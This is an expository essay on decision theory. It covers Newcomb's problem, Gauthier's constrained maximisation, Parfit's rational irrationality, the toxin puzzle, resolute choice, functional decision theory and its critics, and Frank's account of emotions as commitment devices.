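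Whether people should bind themselves to one-boxing now depends on which predictors they are likely to meet. Schwarz imagines a demon who has worked out what each person would do in Newcomb's problem and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for those who would take both boxes. Everybody takes both boxes in the demon's game, so people disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000 and people disposed to two-box get $1,001,000. For someone equally likely to meet this demon and a perfect Predictor, the two-boxing disposition is worth $500 more on average.

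A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that people often reward others for being trustworthy, while demons of this kind are rare. That is probably true, but it means the value of a disposition depends on whom one is likely to meet, just as the shopkeeper's temper was worth having only if it deterred enough of his suppliers.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that the value of a disposition could make the acts it produces rational. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to show that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements even when they would gain by breaking them.

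He uses an example of David Hume's. One farmer's corn will be ripe soon and his neighbour's a little later, and each could use the other's help. Suppose that help is worth $300 to the farmer who gets it and costs the helper $100. Once the first farmer has his corn in, returning the favour would cost him $100 and gain him nothing. The neighbour foresees this, so he does not help, and each misses a gain of $200. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

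A straightforward maximiser, in Gauthier's terms, always does what is best for himself at the time. In Stephen Darwall's summary, a constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements in prisoner's dilemmas and maximises his own utility everywhere else. MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?* that the disposition is to behave morally with people who are similarly disposed, so the constrained maximiser is not an altruist and owes nothing to a neighbour who would cheat him.

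Being a constrained maximiser benefits someone only if other people can tell, at least some of the time, that they are one. Otherwise it would be better to seem trustworthy and then cheat. The philosopher Gregory Kavka had made a similar point about threats in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He argued that deterrence depends only on what the potential wrongdoer believes, so bluffing is generally worth trying. Gauthier replied that people are translucent, meaning that others can read them imperfectly but well enough to make deceit a poor policy.

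How translucent people have to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose the neighbour helps whenever he judges that the first farmer would return the help. The first farmer's average gain is then as follows:

| How often the neighbour judges correctly | Constrained maximiser | Straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $100 | $150 |
| 60 percent | $120 | $120 |
| 80 percent | $160 | $60 |
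| 100 percent | $200 | $0 |

With these stakes, honesty is worthwhile when the neighbour judges character correctly more than 60 percent of the time. This threshold would be lower if help were more valuable or less burdensome to give.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, adds the correction that the neighbour needs to predict what the first farmer will do, because knowing his present disposition doesn't help if it will change before the second harvest. By the time the farmer decides whether to give up the $100, he knows whether he got help, so he faces Newcomb's problem with the opaque box already open.

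A two-boxer could agree with all of this and still advise the farmer to stay at home. Gauthier, however, holds that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that was rational to adopt, so the farmer acts rationally when he goes next door to help. Darwall stresses that Gauthier meant this as the correct theory of rational conduct, not just as a theory that people would be wise to believe.

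### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

Parfit (1984) tests this claim in *Reasons and Persons* with a story about a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one until the man hands over the gold in his safe. Handing it over would be foolish, because the robber might well kill the whole family to stop them from telling the police what car he drove off in. Refusing would also be foolish, because the robber would probably shoot one child to show that he was serious.

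The man remembers reading *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling, and he drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so would like the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the man says it is agony and asks for more. The robber can no longer get anything out of him by threats, so all he can do is run. He also has less reason to kill the man, since a witness in that state could not remember a number plate.

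Parfit claims that on any plausible theory it was rational for the man to take the drug, but that what he does under its influence is very irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". If he is right, it can be rational to acquire a set of motives, and irrational to get rid of them, even when it is not rational to act on them.

Gauthier replied that the man's crazy behaviour benefits him because it convinces the robber that threats are useless. That would make the acts rational by anyone's standards, so Parfit (2001) changes the story in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. The robber now sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so the man doesn't need to do anything else to convince him. Before the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts have only bad effects,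 but it is in his interests to be in the state that causes them. Gauthier's theory implies that the acts are rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

One might object that a drugged man is hardly acting at all, so his case cannot tell us much about people who know what they are doing. Parfit gives the more ordinary example of Kate, a writer who cares most about making her books as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, and she regards this as irrational because she thinks her own happiness is what matters for her. But if she cared less about her books, she would find her work boring and be less happy overall. She can say that her overwork is irrational but that she isn't, because she could stop overworking only by acquiring motives that were worse for her.

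Kate acts voluntarily and understands what she is doing, so her case is closer to the hot-tempered shopkeeper's than the robbery is. He too could say that fighting is a mistake, but that he would be foolish to rid himself of the temper that makes him fight.

### A threat over a coconut

Gauthier changed his theory in response to another of Parfit's examples. Two men are stranded on a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions from the other. One has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, so that he can enslave the other man. The second man protects himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This works until, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

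Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die, since it had been reasonable to expect the disposition to be beneficial. He later held that a person need not stick to a disposition after learning that acquiring it had made their life worse. Parfit then supposes that the disposition had once saved the man's life, so it was worth acquiring even if it kills him now. He also supposes that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so giving up the coconut would not make the man a slave. Gauthier's revised theory still implies that the man should refuse.

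Gauthier could say instead that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is beneficial. The islander could then rationally hand over the coconut and save his life. But the first farmer could also rationally break his promise and stay at home, because once his corn is in, being trustworthy no longer benefits him unless he is negotiating another agreement. This may be Parfit's most damaging argument, because Gauthier set out to show that breaking the promise was irrational.

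The LessWrong essay *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* retells the story with two neighbours. Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore threats, and Tom, who has a bomb, threatens him by mistake. A commenter objected that Joe should have acquired a better disposition, to ignore threats unless they were obviously accidental. This would help if accidents were easy to recognise, but if they weren't, Tom could pretend to have made one. Parfit quotes Gauthier as saying that someone might reasonably expect any exception to make the disposition less valuable. Parfit adds that if threat-ignorers are allowed exceptions for disasters, promise-keepers must be allowed similar ones, which would undermine Gauthier's argument.

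Gauthier also argued that people who accept his theory of rationality do better than people who accept the standard self-interest theory. Parfit replies with an objection he credits to Shelly Kagan. The two theories contradict each other, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, it does not matter that it recommends believing Gauthier's. The benefits of a belief also cannot make it true. A demon might reward people for believing that only people called Bertie who are wearing pink bow ties act rationally, but the belief would still be false.

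### The toxin puzzle

In the robber case, the man can bring about the state that the robber responds to by swallowing something. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that rules out such methods and makes a reward depend only on an intention. A billionaire offers to pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. You do not have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

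The intention to drink is harder to form than it first appears. You know that by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and that drinking will only make you ill, so you expect not to drink. Planning to intend it tonight and change your mind in the morning doesn't help, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink.

You could solve the problem by binding yourself to drink the toxin. You could hire a hitman to kill you if you did not drink, or sign an agreement to give everything you own to the political party you like least in that case. The contract forbids this, and it also forbids paying a hypnotist to implant the intention. You remember Newcomb's problem and hope to find that earlier winners were the people who drank, but nobody has received the offer before.

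Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control, because they are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. People cannot intend something just because they would be rewarded for intending it, any more than they can believe something just because they would be rewarded for believing it. He also concludes that reasons for intending to do something can differ from reasons for doing it. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Alfred Mele says the agents in the puzzle seem to have an excellent reason to intend an act that they have no reason to perform.

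Kavka allows that strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves might have a better chance of winning the money. Such a person would have a reason to drink tomorrow, because she would hate to break her word. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* likewise concludes that ordinary agents cannot form the intention but some unusual ones can, and explains this by a link between intentions and motivating reasons, the reasons that move people to act. If these unusual agents win by finding a reason that most people lack, they do not show that one can intend to do what one sees no reason to do.

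The puzzle arises even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024) models the offer with a fallible lie detector and puts the accuracy of existing ones at roughly 70 to 80 percent. At 75 percent, the expected prize is $750,000 for someone who truthfully says that she intends to drink and $250,000 for someone who says so falsely, so a sincere intention would still be worth $500,000.

Gauthier thinks that a rational person can form the intention, because she would have a reason to drink. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he holds that someone who wants her life to go as well as possible should deliberate in whatever way makes it go best, rather than judge each act by how it would affect her life. Suppose she would pay $10,000 to avoid a day's illness. Intending to drink and then drinking leaves her $990,000 better off than not forming the intention. Taking the money and pouring the toxin away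 would be better still, but she cannot sincerely intend to drink while planning to do that. Gauthier thinks that once she has formed the intention, she should choose only among acts compatible with it, which means drinking.

This explains why she would be lucky to be the kind of person who drinks, but it is less convincing as a reason to drink when the afternoon comes. By then she has the million and can keep it whether or not she makes herself ill. Gauthier can say that someone who reasons like this in the afternoon would have reasoned the same way at midnight and lost the money. That is probably true of most people, but it is about how she got the money, not what drinking would now achieve.

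Gauthier's theory can help her form the intention by midnight only if she believes the theory, and she cannot make herself believe it just because the belief would be worth a million dollars. Parfit raises the same problem about nuclear retaliation. Gauthier thought that people could not intend to retaliate if they believed that retaliation would be irrational, but he conceded that retaliating might be pointless and suicidal. It is hard to see how they could convince themselves that it would be rational.

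### Resolute choice

In a 1990 book, Edward McClennen offered a different account of how to stick to a plan, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent first settles on the best plan and later carries it out because it is her plan, even where she would choose differently if she were starting afresh. Unlike someone who has bound herself, she is still free to do otherwise. A resolute Eve would take her million pieces and leave the next one. A resolute person who had won the billionaire's money would then drink the toxin.

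Greene quotes McClennen, who describes his own book as a defence of "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability". The view is appealing because binding oneself can be expensive or impossible, and a resolute person gets the same benefits without it. It also seems odd for a theory of rationality to recommend hiring a hitman when meaning what one said would be enough.

But if the resolute agent never reconsiders her plan, she is close to having bound herself, since Arntzenius and colleagues count forming a plan and becoming someone who will follow it unreflectively as a way of binding oneself. If she does reconsider, the fact that she made the plan has to outweigh a day of painful illness.

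A plan can provide such a reason when other people are relying on it, or when dropping it might make her less able to trust herself next time. But these are ordinary consequences, which a straightforward maximiser would also count. Resolute choice differs from the standard theory only if the plan still has weight without such consequences, and that claim needs defending. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele, 1996) criticises both McClennen's and Gauthier's attempts to link rationally forming an intention with rationally carrying it out.

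Greene himself proposes what he calls inceptive maximisation, which means acting on the plan that would have had the highest expected value at the beginning, even if some other act has a higher expected value now. He admits that it may seem bizarre to consider how things stood in the past when deciding what to do, but he argues that people who do so tend to be more successful. This is the "why ain'cha rich?" argument again, and a two-boxer will answer that the successful people had better opportunities.

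### A good cause and a good reason

*Desirable vs. Rationality-Enhancing Dispositions* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, distinguishes dispositions that have high expected value overall from those that lead to acts with high expected value. The shopkeeper's temper is valuable, but the acts it leads to are not. He loses $45 less per delivery to cheats than his placid neighbour does, and his fights cost him $10 per delivery. A fight that nobody hears about contributes nothing to the $45.

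Gauthier would deny that one can approve of the temper and still condemn the fights it causes. David Lewis thought it could be rational to intend nuclear retaliation although retaliating would not be rational, and Gauthier answered that people who accept deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require". Parfit replies that such a policy requires only the intention or the disposition. He regards the acts as unwelcome side-effects, and thinks one can accept that they will happen without thinking them rational.

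This fits the robbery well, since the robber would leave whether or not the man burned his manuscripts. It fits Newcomb's problem less well, because the Predictor puts the million in the box when it expects the agent to take one box. One-boxing is therefore not a side effect of a state that the Predictor rewards for some other reason. A commenter on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* argued that only dispositions are of interest, since to take both boxes, an agent would need to be the kind of agent for whom the Predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

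An agent disposed to one-box who can see the million in front of her would lose nothing by taking both boxes. Goldstein (2003), in *Examining boxing and toxin*, describes the Newcomb player as wanting to be a one-boxer by temperament and then to have an unplanned change of temperament when she chooses. The change must be unplanned because a good Predictor would foresee a plan. She cannot count on such a change, but that does not show that taking the extra $1,000 would be a mistake if the change happened.

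Suppose a supplier has just cheated the shopkeeper, nobody else will ever know, and the shopkeeper finds a pill that would calm him for an hour. Taking it would save him the $200 that a fight would cost. If suppliers had expected him to take such pills, they would have cheated him more often, so he had a good reason not to keep any in the shop. But that reason does not make this fight worth $200 now. The good his temper has done him explains why he still has it, and his temper explains why he wants to fight. To show that he also has a reason to fight, one would have to show that more than this quarrel depends on his choice, as functional decision theorists believe it does when other people have predicted what he will do.

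## Should an agent choose its decision procedure rather than its act?

When the shopkeeper asks what a fight would gain him, he takes the supplier's forecast as given, just as a two-boxer takes the contents of the opaque box as given. Functional decision theorists object that a good forecaster may predict by going through the agent's reasoning, in which case the same reasoning produces both the prediction and the choice. An agent who imagines choosing differently should then also imagine that the Predictor foresaw it.

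### One procedure in two places

Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain why dominance seems right in the medical cases and wrong for the boxes. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, answers with a case much like Susan's. In it, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum, which gives some protection.

If a causal decision theorist could bind herself in advance, she would bind herself to take one box, because that would lead the Predictor to fill it. She would not bind herself to avoid gum, because her genes would stay the same and she would lose the gum's protection. So the two cases differ even by her own standards. She can still deny that this gives her a reason to take one box after the prediction.

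Yudkowsky goes further by treating the decision-maker as a computation that can occur in more than one place. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure of finding it on the other, because both depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, and we would learn nothing about the other by painting one green.

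The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think exactly alike. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and someone who defects alone gets $1,001,000. A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both get $1,000. A functional decision theorist asks which choice their shared reasoning should produce, and cooperates.

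Timeless decision theory belongs to the same family as functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The theories differ in detail, but all assess what a decision procedure does wherever someone runs or predicts it.

### What each theory holds fixed

Evidential, causal and functional decision theorists all choose the act a with the highest expected value, but they calculate that value differently. Let V be the value of the outcome and x what the agent has observed:

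EDT: E(V | act = a, observation = x)

CDT: E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E stands for expected value. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it means changing one thing in a model of the world and working out the effects on everything that depends on it, while leaving the rest alone. P is the agent's set of probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision procedure given these inputs. She asks which output of the procedure she already has would be best, rather than picking a procedure from a list.

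In Newcomb's problem with a 99 percent Predictor, the three theories lead her to imagine different things:

| | What the agent supposes | Chance of a full box if she takes one | Chance of a full box if she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | She learns which act she will perform | 99 percent | 1 percent |
| CDT | Her act changes, and whatever it does not cause stays the same | p | p |
| FDT | Her procedure gives a different output, and the prediction changes with it | 99 percent | 1 percent |

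Since p is the same in both columns, the causal calculation still favours both boxes by $1,000. The functional values match the evidential ones, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, but for a different reason. An evidentialist counts every correlation between her act and the world, while a functional decision theorist counts only those that come from her decision procedure or from what her act causes. The functional decision theorist therefore agrees with the causal decision theorist that Susan should smoke, since the lesion does not depend on Susan's decision procedure.

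Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking case is too confused to be useful, partly because it requires people not to know their own desires. They prefer a case about termites. You hear a rumour that your house has a termite infestation, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay.

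An evidentialist who gets this letter pays, because paying would prove that her house is sound. But the letter has no effect on the termites. If the rumour has a 1 percent chance of being true, someone who pays when she gets the letter loses $10,990 on average, including termite damage, and someone who doesn't pay loses $10,000. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay. The tickle defence does not help the evidentialist, since she would pay even if she knew her own mind perfectly.

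### Parfit's hitchhiker

FDT differs from both older theories in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Parfit. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine there. She cannot make him pay once they arrive, but she can tell with 99 percent accuracy whether he is lying. Being left behind would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

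Suppose the hitchhiker has reached the town. Paying will cost him $1,000, and walking away can't put him back in the desert. A causal decision theorist therefore walks away. So does an evidentialist, because he already knows he is safe, and paying would be evidence only that he was $1,000 poorer. Each could have foreseen this in the desert, so neither could honestly have promised to pay, and the driver would probably have left either of them there.

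A functional decision theorist standing at the cash machine asks what would follow from each output of his procedure, including what the driver would have seen in him:

Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Walk away: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

The 1 percent in the first line is the chance that the driver disbelieves an honest man. The man pays, and he would pay any driver who was right more than about 50.03 percent of the time.

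The driver's situation resembles that of Gauthier's first farmer, who has harvested his corn and must decide whether to return the favour. Gauthier said that helping was rational because it expressed a disposition worth having. A functional decision theorist says that paying is the better output of a procedure the driver has already examined, and so assesses the driver's present decision rather than a disposition he acquired earlier.

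Most people probably agree that the man should pay, but many will be thinking that he owes it to someone who saved his life. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these moral overtones may affect people's intuitions, and point out that making both of Newcomb's boxes transparent removes them without changing the problem's structure.

### Both boxes transparent

In their version, the Predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. She sees the million. As Greene pointed out, causal and evidential decision theorists would then both take the extra $1,000. The functional calculation also includes the cases in which the agent would have seen an empty box:

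Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The last term in the first line covers cases where the Predictor is wrong and the agent finds the second box empty and takes the $1,000. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see that the second box is full.

The agent still uses what she sees. Seeing a full box means her procedure has to settle what to do on seeing a full box, but she doesn't use the observation to rule out the empty box when she compares possible responses. Updateless decision theory is so named because the agent does not update, or revise her probabilities on new evidence, before comparing options. She instead asks which response to each possible observation looked best before she observed anything.

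In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2019) argued that this standard gives absurd advice. In his example, someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tried both and prefers hummus. He argued that she should still order avocado under this standard, because it uses her original probabilities. Abram Demski, who works on these theories, replied that the best plan at the start was to order whichever she turned out to like, so she should order hummus. In everyday cases, following the best plan and updating on the evidence lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices when what a person would do on seeing something affects whether she sees it.

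Yudkowsky and Soares add that a rational agent should never expect information to harm her. If the boxes were transparent, an evidentialist would pay for a blindfold, because without seeing whether the box was full she would take only that box, and the Predictor, foreseeing this, would fill it. A functional decision theorist wouldn't need the blindfold, because she would take only that box even if she could see inside.

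### Taking a known loss

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case that could require a larger sacrifice than giving up $1,000. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, which would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once she starts it, only a payment of $1,000 from him can stop it. She starts it and sends him a blackmail letter only if she predicts that he will pay. Causal and evidential decision theorists pay when the letter arrives, which makes them good targets. A functional decision theorist refuses, because no letter comes in most cases where his decision procedure outputs "refuse".

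He still refuses if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly starts the program against 9 in every 10,000 people who would refuse. Someone who would refuse then loses $900 on average, while someone who would pay always gets a letter and loses $1,000. If her error rate were above 1 in 1,000, FDT would advise paying. At 9 in 10,000, a refuser who gets a letter knows that she has misjudged him, but he still lets her ruin him rather than pay $1,000.

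Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, calls such recommendations "insane" in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that you will never face anything like this again. Even if people who refuse to pay are seldom blackmailed, you are being blackmailed now. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove his view to someone who disagrees.

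In MacAskill's more extreme example, you must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted that you would take the left-hand box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and you are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what you did.

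FDT recommends the left-hand box. Someone who takes the left-hand box has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of finding a bomb there, while someone who takes the right-hand box almost certainly pays $100. Unless burning to death is as bad as losing $10²⁶, taking the left-hand box is the better policy. But FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle MacAskill thinks any decision theory must satisfy. Under this principle, an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest payoff.

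Demski accepts the recommendation. He says that a decision problem should specify how people come to face it, and that we should judge people by how well they do across everything that could have happened to them. The bomb story implies other outcomes, and in nearly all of them the person who goes left saves $100. A LessWrong commenter told Schwarz that someone facing blackmail may not be real, only a hypothetical person whose response determines whether the blackmail happens. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself.

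Demski's reply shows that the policy was a good bet. But anyone who takes the left-hand box with the bomb in view knows that she has lost that bet, and her death won't save anyone else $100. The hitchhiker's case is importantly different because his payment confirms that the driver read him correctly, while going left reveals the predictor's one mistake. Someone can think that he should pay and still find it incredible that she should burn, but FDT treats the two cases alike, so that person needs a different theory.

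### If the procedure had given another output

Some also doubt that FDT is clear enough to apply. A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. If a functional decision theorist's procedure outputs "one box", there is no possible world in which it outputs "both" for the same input, but she has to imagine such a world to compare her options.

Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, they are willing to derive anything that follows from it, including contradictions. By that reasoning, if FDT had recommended taking both boxes, the second box would have been empty, but it would also have held a million dollars and a round square. MacAskill tries to picture the nearest world in which arithmetic is different and finds one with different laws of physics and perhaps no atoms, which doesn't help an agent choose between boxes.

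Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a good account of such suppositions. They reply that people manage in practice. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although its falsehood may well be impossible, and most of us can think about how our choices bear on other people's expectations. This reply is fair for someone who has not yet worked out what her procedure will output. But it only gives a reason to hope for a theory of these suppositions, and FDT's formula needs an actual theory, because the graph G has to show what else would change.

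Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected the idea that an agent could avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if she used a different decision procedure. The Predictor has modelled her actual procedure, so she would still have to imagine the prediction changing as if that procedure had behaved differently. Schwarz suggests she instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. Such agents could exist, so this supposition is possible, and he sees no reason why the theory should need anything stronger.

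### When two systems run the same procedure

Even with a good account of impossible suppositions, a functional decision theorist would need to know which parts of the world run her procedure. MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. The two machines compute different things if the sign means the same in both countries, but they compute the same thing in different notation if the foreigners use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which description is correct. If so, whether the Predictor ran the agent's procedure, and therefore what FDT advises, would depend on how someone chose to interpret the Predictor's workings.

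Many predictors don't run the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill describes one that might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Neal describes one that sorts people by birthplace, height and similar facts. These predictions are correlated with the agent's choice but don't seem to depend on her decision procedure, so under FDT she should apparently take both boxes. Demski suggested that functional decision theorists could accept this. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since people who favour one box don't usually ask how the Predictor makes its predictions.

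The right choice may depend on how the Predictor works. Neal, using causal decision theory, also recommends taking both boxes when the Predictor goes by categories and one when it simulates the agent. The right choice is less clear in cases between these two. MacAskill imagines gradually changing a mere cause, such as the lesion, into a predictor, and finds it implausible that some tiny change should switch the right answer from two boxes to one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a cruder model of the agent weakens the dependence between prediction and decision without removing it, which would make the change gradual. But no one has a method for measuring how much dependence remains, and Yudkowsky and Soares call working out such dependencies from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

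### Which theory does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT) mainly by arguing that agents who follow it do better. They say everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange to hide textbooks from her in case they taught her a correct theory that made her worse off. MacAskill answers that what he would want for a daughter depends on the world she lives in, and that he would hope she did not follow FDT if people burned functional decision theorists at the stake.

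Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory wins in every problem, and restrict their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. They admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz doubts that there is a neutral definition. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because her winnings also depend on the contents of a box she does not control.

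He also offers a case in which FDT seems to make people's lives worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he should have children. A causal decision theorist in his position stays childless and is happier. This case is particularly awkward for FDT because its defenders recommend it for its results, and the father's choice was over before the man was born.

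The two sides disagree partly because they measure success differently. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He imagines a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow a single theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would give people the highest average utility.

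In his model of Newcomb's problem, an act can't influence the prediction, but the theory a person follows can, for example through eye movements or brain activity that the Predictor observes. Suppose the policy-maker switches everybody from EDT to CDT. Each person gains the $1,000 in the transparent box. Let Δ be the resulting increase in the chance that the Predictor expects two-boxing. The switch costs each person Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so it is worthwhile only if

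Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

If the Predictor goes only by people's birthplace, Δ is 0 and CDT does better by $1,000. If people's theory completely determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and EDT does better by $999,000. This is Greene's second experiment, which varies the theory and lets the Predictor respond, with a formula for the result.

Sjölander mentions FDT only in a footnote, but his result covers any theory that gives everyone the same answer, provided the Predictor treats theories with the same answer alike. A functional decision theorist who took both boxes when the prediction ignored her procedure, and one box when the prediction followed it, would match the better theory at both extremes, which counts in FDT's favour by the policy-maker's measure. Sjölander also proposes a personal decision theory, which tells people to maximise their own expected utility instead of the population's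 average. It can beat CDT when smoking suits some people and harms others, but in Newcomb's problem it recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

But a person facing the boxes is not setting policy for a population. MacAskill would therefore assess acts and characters separately, as other causal decision theorists do, and use causal decision theory for both. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for the best procedure to live by, so he finds it odd to present FDT as a rival to theories about acts. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, likewise holds that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable. A commenter objected that the post wins the argument by defining decision theory this way.

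### Commitments one would have made

Some people who like FDT's advice but not its claims about rationality suggest reading it as loyalty to one's own commitments. Everyone agrees that the hitchhiker would gladly have bound himself to pay if he had thought of it before he got lost. He could resolve in advance to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. When he reaches the cash machine, he can admit that paying gains him nothing and still pay out of loyalty to his earlier self.

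This makes FDT's advice easier to understand, since people do sometimes keep resolutions they would rather drop. It also lets a causal decision theorist make the resolution without believing that keeping it will be rational. The idea is close to McClennen's resolute choice, but it extends to plans the person never made. It does not answer the hardest questions. The agent still has to work out what a prediction depends on before she can tell which commitment would have been good, and when she sees the bomb, she may not think loyalty to her earlier self is worth dying for.

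### Following through without anger

Schwarz thinks a simpler way to build someone who resists blackmail is to change what he wants. A man with enough pride would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than pay her. Refusing has the better consequences by his own standards, so it is already the rational choice under causal decision theory (CDT). Schwarz notes that functional decision theorists rarely face blackmail, but neither do "CDT agents with a vengeful streak."

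Anger could work in this way by making revenge worthwhile to the person who takes it. FDT implies that an agent who follows through as a matter of policy does not need anger. Suppose that suppliers predict the shopkeeper by working out how he will decide, and that he cares only about money. He loses $15 per delivery if his procedure outputs "fight" and $50 if it outputs "let it go", so he fights, even if nobody will ever hear of it and even if he has taken the pill that calms him for an hour.

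His policy would also make him fight more selectively than anger would. Each cheated delivery costs him $300 if he fights, so fighting is better than losing $50 on every delivery only if suppliers cheat him less than one time in six. If they cheated him more often than that despite expecting a fight, he would let the matter drop, while an enraged man might keep fighting. He would also let it drop if suppliers cheated everyone equally often without trying to predict anyone's response.

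However, this works only if suppliers can foresee a calm man's decision and their forecast depends on how he decides. Real suppliers are more likely to go by his past behaviour, his reputation, or how red his face gets. None of these is a model of his reasoning, so FDT may give him no more reason than CDT does to fight when nobody will find out. A flushed face may also convince suppliers when a calm man's policy would not. If so, anger might be useful because other people can see it, though a perfectly predictable agent could do without it.

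## Does a quick temper pay by deterring others?

Some economists have built a theory of emotion on the idea that visible anger makes people believe threats they would otherwise ignore.

### Threats and promises that need a guarantor

Thomas Schelling, whose book inspired the father in Parfit's armed-robbery story, studied how people can gain by limiting their own freedom. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his army. The enemy then knows that the army cannot retreat, and may retreat instead.

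Promises can need similar help. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises not to, but both know he will have no reason to keep his word once free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then blackmail him if he talked.

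Emotions might serve the same purpose without bridges or blackmail. Frank (1988), in *Passions within Reason*, gave the best-known version of this idea, though he credits several people with having had it earlier, including Schelling in 1978. The economist Jack Hirshleifer developed it in a 1984 working paper, later published as *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987). Frank thought these writers had neglected how other people find out what someone is disposed to feel, and he devoted much of his book to that question.

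In his opening example, Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith wants. If Smith steals it and Jones presses charges, Jones will get it back and Smith will spend 60 days in jail, but the day in court will cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has no reason to build a reputation for toughness. Smith can safely take the briefcase if he knows that Jones cares only about money, but he will leave it alone if he knows that Jones would get angry enough to give up a day's pay, or a week's, to see him punished.

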